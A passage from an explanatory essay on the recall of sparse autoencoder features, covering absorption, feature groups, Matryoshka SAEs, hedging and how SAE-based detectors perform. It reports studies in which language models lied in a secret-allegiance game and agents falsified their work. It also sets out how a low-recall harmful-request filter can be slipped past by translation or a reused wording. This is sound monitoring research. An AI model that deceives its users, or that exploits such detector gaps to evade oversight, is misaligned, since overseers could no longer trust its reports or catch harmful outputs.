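With $\beta = 0.5$, the method picks the pug feature first, which leaves the labradors and the poodle uncovered. The pug-face feature now scores zero because it catches no new dogs. The pet feature drops to 0.33 because its firings on pugs now count against it, along with its five false firings. The labrador feature scores 0.95 and joins the group, which then catches nine of the ten dogs with no false firings, raising the group's F1 from 0.67 to 0.95. The method stops there because no feature fires on the poodle.

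With $\beta = 1$, the method picks the pet feature first. Only the poodle is left uncovered, so the method stops with an F1 of 0.75 and five false firings. Features added later can cover missed examples but can't remove false firings, so it makes sense to favor precision when choosing each feature. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern with their bird photographs. With $\beta = 1$, the score was high after the first pick but soon stopped rising, while lower values of $\beta$ needed larger groups and reached higher final scores.

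### Do groups match human labels better?

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on the labelled bird photographs and on everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, at widths from 128 to 4,096. For every type of SAE, groups of up to three features matched the labels better, as measured by F1, than the best single feature. F1 combines precision and recall, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from recall. All the SAEs still scored well below a linear probe trained on the same labels.

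For a Matryoshka SAE on the everyday scenes, choosing features step by step worked much better than taking the ten with the best individual F1 scores. The step-by-step method scored 0.34 at width 256 and 0.40 at width 2,048, compared with 0.08 and 0.16. These figures are F1 scores minus the score of an untrained SAE, which corrects for a wider SAE's greater chance of a lucky match. Scores levelled off at about three features per group, and when Klotz and colleagues allowed 20, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

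A group can also match the labels for the wrong reason. The feature that best matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis-related photographs, one of which showed no ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird or remove one object from a scene. They kept about 2,900 pairs of bird photographs and 2,500 pairs of scenes, and checked whether the group switched on or off as it should.

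Wider SAEs often did worse on this second test. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the labels improved up to a width of 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the match with the labels levelled off at a width of 512 to 1,024. The response to edits declined at larger widths in three of the four types of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 but scored lower overall. The declines were milder with DINOv2.

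Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate widths. Their dictionaries are far smaller than those for language models, and their data are much less varied, so one can't infer from this advice how wide a language-model SAE should be.

### Groups need labels, and absorption needs large groups

Both studies needed labels to choose the features in a group. A researcher with labels could also train a linear probe, which would usually detect the concept better. A group is more useful for finding out how an SAE has divided up a concept the researcher already knows about.

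Groups work well for a split like the one between lowercase and uppercase L, where two features cover everything. They are an inefficient fix for absorption. Adding feature 1085 in Gemma 2 2B to a group for words that start with S would fill the gap at "short" without adding false firings. But that feature fires because the word is "short", so it doesn't help with other S-words the main feature misses. If the main feature missed 100 words and a different feature had absorbed each one, the group would need 101 features for full coverage, and a group of three would still miss 98 words.

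A researcher would also have to test the group of features on words that weren't used to choose it, as with a label that lists exceptions. Chanin and colleagues warn that, because of absorption, describing what a model does may take many more features than people expect.

### Sparser SAEs miss more

The simplest change to training is to let more features fire at once, which raises the SAE's L0. Chanin and colleagues took the feature closest to each first-letter probe in every Gemma Scope SAE of width 16,000 or 65,000. These features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. An intruder test would presumably give the sparser SAEs higher scores, even though their features have lower recall.

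F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these values as optimal, because the pattern varied from letter to letter. None of the SAEs matched the probe at any L0.

*SynthSAEBench* found the same trade-off in artificial data, where an average of 34 of the 16,384 known features are active in each activation. It trained several types of SAE with 4,096 features each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. As in Gemma, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision.

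A Matryoshka SAE had the best F1, about 0.88. Its average recall must have been at least 79%, because an F1 that high requires that much recall even with perfect precision. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, with a recall of 0.968 and a precision of 0.980.

The two F1 scores cover slightly different features. The probes were for the 4,096 most common known features, while each SAE feature counts towards the known feature it matches best. An SAE of this width can match at most a quarter of the known features, and the score leaves out the rest. Still, every feature in these data is a direction by design, which is the situation SAEs are built for, so the shortfall can't be explained by a model representing its concepts in some other way.

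### How Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption

Allowing more active features reduces the pressure towards absorption but costs precision. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change what the SAE has to reconstruct. They arrange the dictionary in nested parts, like Russian dolls. The smallest part must reconstruct the activation by itself, then the next part (which includes the smallest), and so on up to the whole dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors at every size:

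$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

The two-direction example of absorption shows why this helps. On "short", the activation is $p + c$, where $p$ is "starts with S" and $c$ is whatever else distinguishes the word. Suppose the inner part contains only the S feature, and the whole dictionary also contains the "short" feature. The inner part and the whole dictionary also each have a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of their activations.

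| Loss on the word "short" | Separate features | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner part alone | $1 + \lambda$ | $2$ |
| Whole dictionary | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Total | $1 + 3\lambda$ | $2 + 1.41\lambda$ |

In an ordinary SAE, only the middle row counts, so absorption gives the lower loss at any penalty above zero. Here it does so only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 0.63, because the inner part can't reconstruct "short" when the S feature doesn't fire.

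Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features in five nested sizes on Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with other SAEs on SAEBench. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | Batch TopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

So they nearly eliminated measured absorption at a small cost in reconstruction. Training took about 50% longer.

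They also found a real case of a female-name feature that misses "Lily", in a small model trained on children's stories. The feature fired on "Lily" in an SAE with 300 features but not in an ordinary one with 1,000. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general female-name feature that still fired on it.

### Feature hedging

The inner part of a Matryoshka SAE is a very narrow SAE, which makes it prone to *feature hedging*. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes some of the second concept into the feature for the first. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the pressure to reconstruct accurately, and it gets worse in narrower SAEs.

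The inner S feature illustrates this too. Suppose that it can point anywhere between $p$ and $c$, at an angle $\theta$ from $p$, and that its activation is the length of the input along its own direction. If a share $a$ of inputs are other S-words and a share $b$ are "short", the expected reconstruction error is

$$a \sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2b/a$, so the best direction leans towards "short" if "short" ever occurs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data in which $a$ was 0.20 and $b$ was 0.05. The formula gives an angle of about 13 degrees, so the ratio of the child direction to the parent direction in the feature should be about 0.24. In the trained feature, the ratio was about a quarter.

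This hedging does not create a gap, because it makes the S feature fire more strongly on "short". But if the second concept sometimes occurs without the first, the feature may fire on it anyway, which lowers precision. If the two concepts tend to exclude each other, the SAE mixes in a *negative* amount of the second. The feature then responds more weakly when both are present and may fall below its threshold, which lowers recall.

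Bolik and colleagues may have seen such losses in small SAEs trained on ten artificial features. When an input combined two of the artificial features, some SAE features that had fired on one of them alone did not fire, while hardly any unexpected ones did. They suggest hedging as a plausible cause. With 50 or 100 artificial features, fewer SAE features failed to fire, especially in wider SAEs.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new features now represent. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was strongest at widths of 4,096 and below, but some remained at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case, the new feature fired on style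 sheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

Narrowing an SAE to prevent absorption would therefore increase hedging, and a Matryoshka SAE replaces some absorption with hedging. But absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general feature's encoder, while hedging adds some of it, so the two effects can offset each other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso use this by giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel.

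One Matryoshka SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B gave each nested part 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including probing, and still scored well on absorption. Its developers don't expect this weighting to remove either fault completely, because different features may need different weights.

### Do newer designs have better recall?

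A low absorption score doesn't guarantee high recall. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main S feature fires on seven of ten S-words and other features cover the remaining three. Recall is 70% and absorption is 30%. If no other feature covered those three words, recall would still be 70%, but absorption would be zero. (The paper says that the score would flag this second case as a bad collapse, but its own definition counts only the misses that other features cover.)

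The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 in Matryoshka SAEs shows that they fixed one cause of missed instances, but not how many instances they still miss. Tian and colleagues also saw recall fall as width increased in Matryoshka SAEs, among others.

Researchers still tend to judge new designs by SAEBench scores. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) retrained a Matryoshka SAE seven times to find a core of 197 features that stayed useful. They report that several of these scores improved. None of the newest designs seems to have a published recall figure for named concepts in ordinary text.

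Artificial data, whose true features are known, allow a more direct comparison. *SynthSAEBench* includes Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time, subtracting what each explains before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction of any type tested but a poor F1. Packing the known features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, improved these SAEs' reconstruction further but lowered their F1. A more flexible way of choosing which features fire can evidently improve reconstruction by using accidental overlaps, without finding the right features.

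The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on these data may depend on how they are trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate run on the same benchmark, with different settings, that measured how closely the SAEs' decoder directions matched the known ones. With 100 active features, plain TopK SAEs had the highest average cosine similarity, 0.825, and Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest, 0.375. This conflicts with the original benchmark results, in which Matryoshka SAEs also had the best-matching directions. However, cosine similarity doesn't measure recall, since absorption can leave the decoder direction intact.

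The highest F1 so far comes from an experiment described in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, in which Claude worked on the benchmark autonomously. Claude found a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010, turned it into an encoder, and combined it with the Matryoshka design. F1 rose overnight from 0.88 to 0.95, which implies an average recall of at least 90%. The improvements had not yet been checked on language models. A commenter, apparently the author, suspects that many of the gains come from over-optimising for this particular set of artificial data, and plans to test the design on sets with different properties.

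## When does low recall matter?

Neither grouping features nor new training methods have removed all the gaps in recall, so anyone who uses an SAE feature has to decide whether those gaps matter for their purpose. They matter most when someone takes the feature not firing as evidence that the concept is absent. If a conclusion depends only on inputs where the feature fires, high precision may be enough.

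| Use | Example of an inference | Effect of missed instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting harmful requests | The feature is silent, so this request can go through | A harmful request gets an answer |
| Counting a concept | The concept occurs in 8% of replies | The count is too low |
| Concluding that a concept is absent | No deception feature fired, so the model was honest | The conclusion may be false |
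| Removing a concept | We switched off the gender features, so the classifier ignores gender | Some gender information remains |
| Proposing a hypothesis | Headlines that express surprise get more clicks | None, if someone then checks the headlines themselves |
| Finding something unexpected | Some training examples contain this odd phrase | None, because one real example is enough |

### A filter that catches four in five

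Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 500 ask for help with making weapons. A feature fires on 400 of the 500 and on nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8. A recall of 0.8 is not pessimistic, given what Tian and colleagues and Anthropic measured. A dashboard of the feature's 20 strongest examples shows 20 requests about weapons, and it would still do so if the feature fired on only 100 of the 500.

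A filter that blocks every request on which the feature fires lets through 100 harmful requests, one in five of all the harmful ones. Spot checks would be slow to reveal this because the 100 are spread among the 999,600 requests that pass. A reviewer would have to read about 30,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request.

How bad this is depends on which requests the feature misses. If the misses follow no pattern, someone who sends five harmful requests on different subjects will get all five through about once in 3,000 tries. An SAE gives the same result every time it sees the same text, though, so a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it. But if the 100 missed requests are the ones written in French, a French speaker will get all five through every time, and anyone who hears about the gap can use a translator. As more people do so, the feature's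 recall will fall below 0.8, even though the feature hasn't changed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes such a gap in a Gemma 2 9B feature with the automatic description "mentions of living rooms". The feature separated English sentences with and without the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on its translation into any of 15 other languages, and it did not fire on the French translation at all. Someone reading only its English examples would have had no reason to suspect this.

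### Counts and absences

Random misses do less damage to counts. If a feature is known to catch 80% of a concept's occurrences, dividing the count by 0.8 corrects it. Comparisons don't need the correction if recall is the same on both sides. Suppose a feature for hedging fires on 8% of one model's replies and 6% of another's. With a recall of 0.8 for both, the true rates are 10% and 7.5%, and the first model still hedges more. But if the feature catches only half of the second model's hedges, perhaps because that model words them differently, the true rates are 10% and 12%, and the second model hedges more.

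*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares collections of text by counting the documents on which each feature fires, but sensibly uses these counts only to find candidate differences. A language model then checks every response for the property. In one example, this check showed that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The feature's misses do not affect that figure, though the language model's errors do.

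Low recall is a bigger problem when someone uses a feature to conclude that something is absent. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a transcript contains a lie, and has a lie feature with no false firings and a recall of 0.8. If the feature does not fire, the chance of a lie falls to 17%. With a recall of 0.2, it falls only to 44%, so the reviewer has learned very little.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a game where the model secretly led one faction and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once. Gemma Scope features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies the researchers examined. These features may respond to text *about* deception, which would make the labels wrong. In that case, the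 features could have excellent recall for their real concept and still be useless for catching lies. The study is small and preliminary, and it gives no recall figure, but it shows why the inactivity of a feature with a promising label is poor evidence that a model is being honest.

### What the detection studies measured

The two best-known tests of SAEs as detectors report AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and can be high even when recall is poor. The weapons feature, treated as either on or off, ranks a harmful request above a harmless one 80% of the time and ties the rest of the time. A tie counts as half, so the feature's AUC is 0.9.

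With graded scores, the difference can be larger. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe, with no SAE involved, for detecting when AI agents falsify things. Its AUC was 0.979. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even a 1% rate would be far too high for the chatbot above, because it would produce about 10,000 false alarms for 500 harmful requests.

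Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The five types of ordinary probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the model's activations directly.

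They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first without SAE probes and then with them. When SAE probes were included, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC on test data fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong. On eight datasets with altered test inputs, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

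This is strong evidence that ordinary probes separate known concepts at least as well as SAE features do. Apart from the living-room case, the study provides little evidence about recall because it did not fix a threshold and count misses.

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a task closer to the weapons filter. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. To make the test harder, they added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests, and kept some of them out of the training data. They also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

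| Detector | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC above 0.999 |
| Best single SAE feature | Much worse, could not fit the data | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap, which was also measured in AUC. Smith and colleagues list "poor feature sensitivity" among their reasons for putting less effort into SAEs, but this experiment didn't measure sensitivity.

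One of their results helps explain the gap. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. For the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this probe did worse than one trained on the raw activations, by 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Absorption would not cause this loss, because it leaves the concept's direction in the reconstruction. The SAEs had evidently lost some of the information, so no choice of features would recover it.

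In an exchange about the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this kind of experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find the right features, because even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. I think this is right as far as the probing results go. One of the DeepMind authors replied that they were pessimistic for many reasons, including absorption, missing features and low sensitivity, and that the size of the gap still suggested SAEs were failing to find the right concepts.

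### Studies that do report recall

Detection studies that report recall for SAE features are rare, and the results of the most practical one favour SAEs. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a filter for personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. Letting personal data through was the worst error, so Goodfire compared detection methods by recall. For privacy reasons, it had to train them on invented messages.

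On real messages, the SAE probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations. They matched a fine-tuned language model when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, but did worse when covering half of them was enough. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. This is a company's account of its own product, but it does report recall on real messages. Goodfire suggests that a fairly narrow SAE, with about 33,000 features, may have helped by limiting feature splitting. The filter combines many features through a *random forest*, a classifier made of many decision trees, so its recall is weak evidence of any single feature's recall.

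The 2026 evidence is less encouraging. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used combinations of SAE features to detect a concept they had left out of the training data. Precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.61, so nearly all of the detections were right, but the detector missed almost two in five instances of the concept. Monitoring for a new kind of harm poses a similar problem, because the SAE may have no feature for it, only features that cover part of it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear advantage for SAE features over raw activations in detecting lies by Gemma 2 27B, but it too compares overall separation.

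### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong job. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it, while in discovery the researcher is looking for the concept. They think SAEs are especially good for discovery because an SAE supplies a long list of concepts to search, whereas someone has to choose the concept before using a probe.

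Their main example is the method from Movva et al.'s *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It trains an SAE on representations of texts, picks the features that best predict some outcome, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives.

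Low recall does little harm once a feature has suggested a hypothesis, because nobody has to rely on the feature after that. A person or a language model can label every headline for surprise and test the hypothesis on those labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument, and accept that unreliable features directly harm detection and steering.

The DeepMind team made a discovery of this kind while preparing its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team would still have noticed this problem if the feature had missed a third of the questions.

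Low recall matters when features are used to generate hypotheses, because later checks can't recover a hypothesis that never came up. Suppose a feature has perfect precision for a rare concept, and the texts it misses have the same outcomes as those it catches. If its recall is 0.2, it fires on only a fifth of the texts that contain the concept, so detecting the same effect takes about five times as much data as it would with perfect recall. In a fixed dataset, a real effect may therefore go undetected and never be proposed as a hypothesis.

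Marks values a use of SAEs that doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. A researcher who knows this can find the SAE's gender features and switch them off, even without labelled data that isolate gender. The method depends on the recall of those features, but measuring that recall would require the labels the researcher lacks.

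### When the label is too broad

Discovery is also harder when a description is broader than its feature. Suppose a feature fires only on posts about pugs, which get 20 extra clicks on average, while posts about other dogs get none. If the language model describes the feature as "mentions of dogs" and pugs make up a fifth of dog posts, a researcher who checks all dog posts will find an average gain of four clicks. That effect may not be significant in a small dataset, so the researcher may discard a real finding. With enough data it will be significant, but someone may then start posting about labradors and get no extra clicks.

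*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* shows that if a feature predicts the outcome, a *sufficiently accurate* description of the feature predicts it too. "Mentions of dogs" is not accurate enough for this guarantee to apply. The way the descriptions are written makes such errors likely. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), the language model compares the texts that activate a feature most strongly with texts that don't activate it. Unless the second group happens to include another kind of dog, such as a labrador, "dogs" distinguishes the two groups as well as "pugs" does.

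Once the posts have labels, the researcher can catch this by looking separately at the dog posts that don't activate the feature. If those posts get no extra clicks, the description is too broad. The researcher can also test new examples. Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts used to train Tulu 3, a language model, tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct". When they wrote new prompts, some coding questions with several parts and a named character also triggered the phrase, so "mathematics" alone would have been a poor description of the trigger.

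### Circuits with missing parts

Circuit analysis tries to explain a model's output by tracing how features affect each other. Some of its conclusions require precise features but not high recall. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite a case in which a "rabbit" feature was active after a model had written the first line of a rhyming couplet and before it began the second, which ended in "rabbit". This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. The argument holds even if the feature misses rabbits elsewhere, but it would fail if the feature fired on every animal.

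Claims that a feature plays no part are riskier. To find out whether Gemma 2 uses first-letter information when it spells "short", a researcher might switch off the main "starts with S" feature. This would change nothing, because the feature is already inactive on that word. The researcher could conclude that the model doesn't use first-letter information, when the "short" feature supplies it.

Averaging over many words hides the problem in a different way. Take 1,000 S-words, with a main feature that covers 900 of them and 100 single-word features that have each absorbed one of the rest. Suppose that removing whichever feature represents the letter lowers the model's score for S by 6, roughly as it did for "short". Averaged over all the words, the main feature has an effect of 5.4 and each of the others has an effect of 0.006. A complete account needs all 101 features, but any reasonable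 cut-off for keeping the circuit small would remove the 100 single-word features, leaving a one-feature account that is wrong for a tenth of the words.

The number of routes also grows if an SAE at a later layer has gaps of its own, because information about the first letter can then pass from main feature to main feature, from main to specific, from specific to main, or between two specific features. How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Marks thinks that if interpretability is going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should already be useful, and an account that covers nine words in ten might meet that standard. Someone who wants to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception also needs to account for the remaining cases.
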